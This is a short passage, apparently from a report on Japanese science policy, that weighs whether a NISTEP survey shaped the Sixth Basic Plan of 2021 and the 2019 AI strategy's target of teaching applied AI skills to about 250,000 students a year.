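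The link to the Sixth Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in March 2021, is harder to establish. The plan supports training in data science and AI, the measure that respondents favoured for AI methods. But the government's AI strategy of 11 June 2019 had already set a target of teaching applied AI skills to about 250,000 students a year. The survey's repeat questionnaire closed three days later, and NISTEP published the results in October, so the results cannot have prompted that target. Respondents may even have had the government's plans in mind when they answered.
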